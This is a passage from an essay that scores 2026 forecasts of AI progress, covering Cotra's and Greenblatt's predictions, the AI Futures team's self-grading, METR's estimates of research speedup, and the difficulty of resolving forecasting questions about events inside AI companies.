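Other forecasters disagreed about whether the revision was too large or too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but thought that people moving their dates now should have done so months earlier. Mowshowitz had pointed out the week before that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but decided within weeks that people were updating too quickly. One reason was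 that Google DeepMind had caught up in public models, when it should have fallen further behind if AI's help with research were decisive, since its data on automated research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

### Predictions that came due sooner

Cotra's predictions are easier to score because she gave them a deadline. In January 2026 she published a list on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, for the situation on 31 December:

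| Prediction | Median | 20th to 80th percentile | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon from METR | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | Reports of about a working week |
| Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | Not given | 161 in August |
| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | About $55 billion for the first two by April |

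She also gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research, 5% to AI that beats the top human expert in every field, and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control.

Cotra revised her time-horizon prediction after about a month. When she made it, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. She predicted 24 because recent growth might be faster than that trend. Then METR tested Claude Opus 4.6. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that after ten more months of such progress, agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

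She also saw that the new guess might be impossible to score. METR was running out of tasks, and year-long projects may be little more than bundles of week-long ones. If agents can divide up the work well enough, an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, and its time horizon would then mean little. Even with METR's longer tasks in November, Kinniment and colleagues described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

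The index may turn out closer to Cotra's prediction. If it rises at 15 points a year from its August score of 161, it will reach about 167 by the end of December, or about 172 at twice that rate. Cotra may therefore have been nearly right about this measure of AI progress while missing another, forecast on the same day, by a factor of two or more.

Even revenue forecasts can be hard to score, because the starting figure may be uncertain. Cotra predicted $17 billion for 2025, and the total was $30.5 billion. From the organisers' starting figure of $4.5 billion, she had in effect predicted that revenue would roughly quadruple, and it grew nearly sevenfold. But that starting figure may have been too low. A friend of hers thought it was $6.4 billion, in which case revenue grew less than fivefold and her growth forecast was closer than it first looked.

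Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a prediction closer to what the explosion argument depends on. He expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that, as of April, AI had made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above Greenblatt's range, but it doesn't quite refute the prediction, since most of METR's team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3. Greenblatt's April estimate could also have been right at the time, since it is close to the 1.2 that the AI Futures team used for May. The mistake may have been about how fast the speedup would grow.

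Greenblatt had already found one clear error, an underestimate of how much better AI does on software tasks when it can easily check its own work. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but by spring they seemed to be about 20 times as long. Partly for this reason, Greenblatt raised the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

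The same post warns that subtracting one milestone's median date from another's can overstate the time to prepare between them. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at everything are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, Greenblatt expects a gap of only about 1.75 years. The medians are further apart because each milestone has some chance of a very long delay, and these delays add up, which pushes the later median back.

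The AI Futures team also graded its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. The original estimate grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. When they instead counted each prediction separately, the original grades had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

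The 65% figure also depends on what is averaged. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that it came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, whereas AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Uplift matters most for an intelligence explosion. By November, the team thought the speedup from AI was ahead of the scenario. Either uplift rose extraordinarily fast in a few months, or at least one of the two estimates was far off.

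### Questions put to several forecasters

In 2025, METR ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute to test whether a milestone could settle a disagreement. They asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

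The forecasters then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The groups' medians became 20.5% and 18%, almost the same, but only because the superforecasters changed their estimates. Imagining that AI had scored well on day-long research problems made little difference to either group's estimates, partly because many forecasters already expected this by 2027. These results modestly support using AI performance on long research projects as a warning sign.

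The experts and superforecasters agreed much less about what would follow. METR also asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18%, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this. The question had avoided the term "AGI", but the forecasters used it anyway and disagreed about what it meant.

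The exact medians mean little, because there were 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. But it is plausible that a narrower question led people to agree more about whether automated research would speed up AI, while they disagreed as much as before about whether that would be dangerous.

Questions on prediction platforms have a similar problem. In spring 2025, AGI questions on Metaculus and Manifold had medians around 2031, and some readers compared them with the *AI 2027* forecast for a superhuman coder. These are different events with different tests:

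| Question | What would settle it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General AI (Metaculus) | One system passes several tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | An AI could automate AI research without passing |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A vote of the expert panel | Forecasters have to predict other people's opinions |
| 80% success on eight-hour software tasks (same institute) | A benchmark result | Real research may be much harder |
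| Threefold acceleration (pilot study) | The judgement of a hypothetical expert panel | Nobody has convened the panel |
| Nearly full automation of AI research (Cotra) | How much progress would slow if a company fired its technical staff | No company will try it |

The software question is the easiest to score. The last two are closer to what the explosion argument depends on, but to score them someone has to judge a situation that nobody can observe directly.

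### Exposed mistakes or false confidence

One explanation for all these errors is that mistakes are easier to see in precise forecasts than in vague ones. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones are more useful. Cotra saw within weeks that 24 hours was too low, and Greenblatt could say that a factor of 4 should have been 20. Redwood Research regretted that Anthropic made no intermediate predictions alongside its forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. If that forecast is wrong, Anthropic will have had far fewer chances to notice before then.

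The other explanation is that precise milestones make people too confident about things they understand poorly. In August 2026 the AI Futures team grew somewhat more confident because its three methods agreed, and less than three months later METR's findings contradicted its model. One such surprise proves little, because a model that makes dozens of predictions should get a few badly wrong. But this one concerned how much AI speeds up AI research, which the rest of the model depends on and which had been the main reason for the December 2025 change to later dates.

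Both explanations seem right, but for different parts of a forecast. Precision has clearly helped with quantities that people can measure within a year, such as time horizons, but no one has yet shown that it helps to date an SAR. The team corrected its estimate of the speedup because it had written the estimate down. It then used the corrected figure to produce a median of February 2027, which looks far more exact than a guess about what drives progress at one company can justify.

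### When the event happens inside a company

Forecasters outside the AI companies may also have to correct their forecasts without seeing the evidence. According to 凤凰网, the AI Futures team considers the factor of 1.9 well supported by a curve that METR published. The team says there is much less public evidence that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and the figure of 1.7 depends on that claim.

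Forecasters must therefore either trust company employees or ignore them. In April the AI Futures Project noted that researchers it respected at AI companies expected automated research sooner than the project did, and kept saying so in private. It gave these claims only a little weight, since many other researchers disagreed. That was reasonable, because employees can be caught up in their company's optimism, but some of them may have already seen the internal data that persuaded METR seven months later.

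The delay also makes questions hard to resolve. METR first said publicly on 5 November that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by 15 July. A question that closed at the end of October would have resolved as "no" on public evidence, and forecasters who had said "yes" would have lost points even if they were right. If this happened often, scoring would reward forecasters for predicting announcements instead of events.

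Question writers could reduce the problem by setting one date for the event and a later date for deciding whether it happened, and by naming an evaluator with access to the company. This approach would still depend on the company's cooperation. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report. METR has studied only one company in this depth, so a question about the first SAR anywhere would need similar access to other companies.
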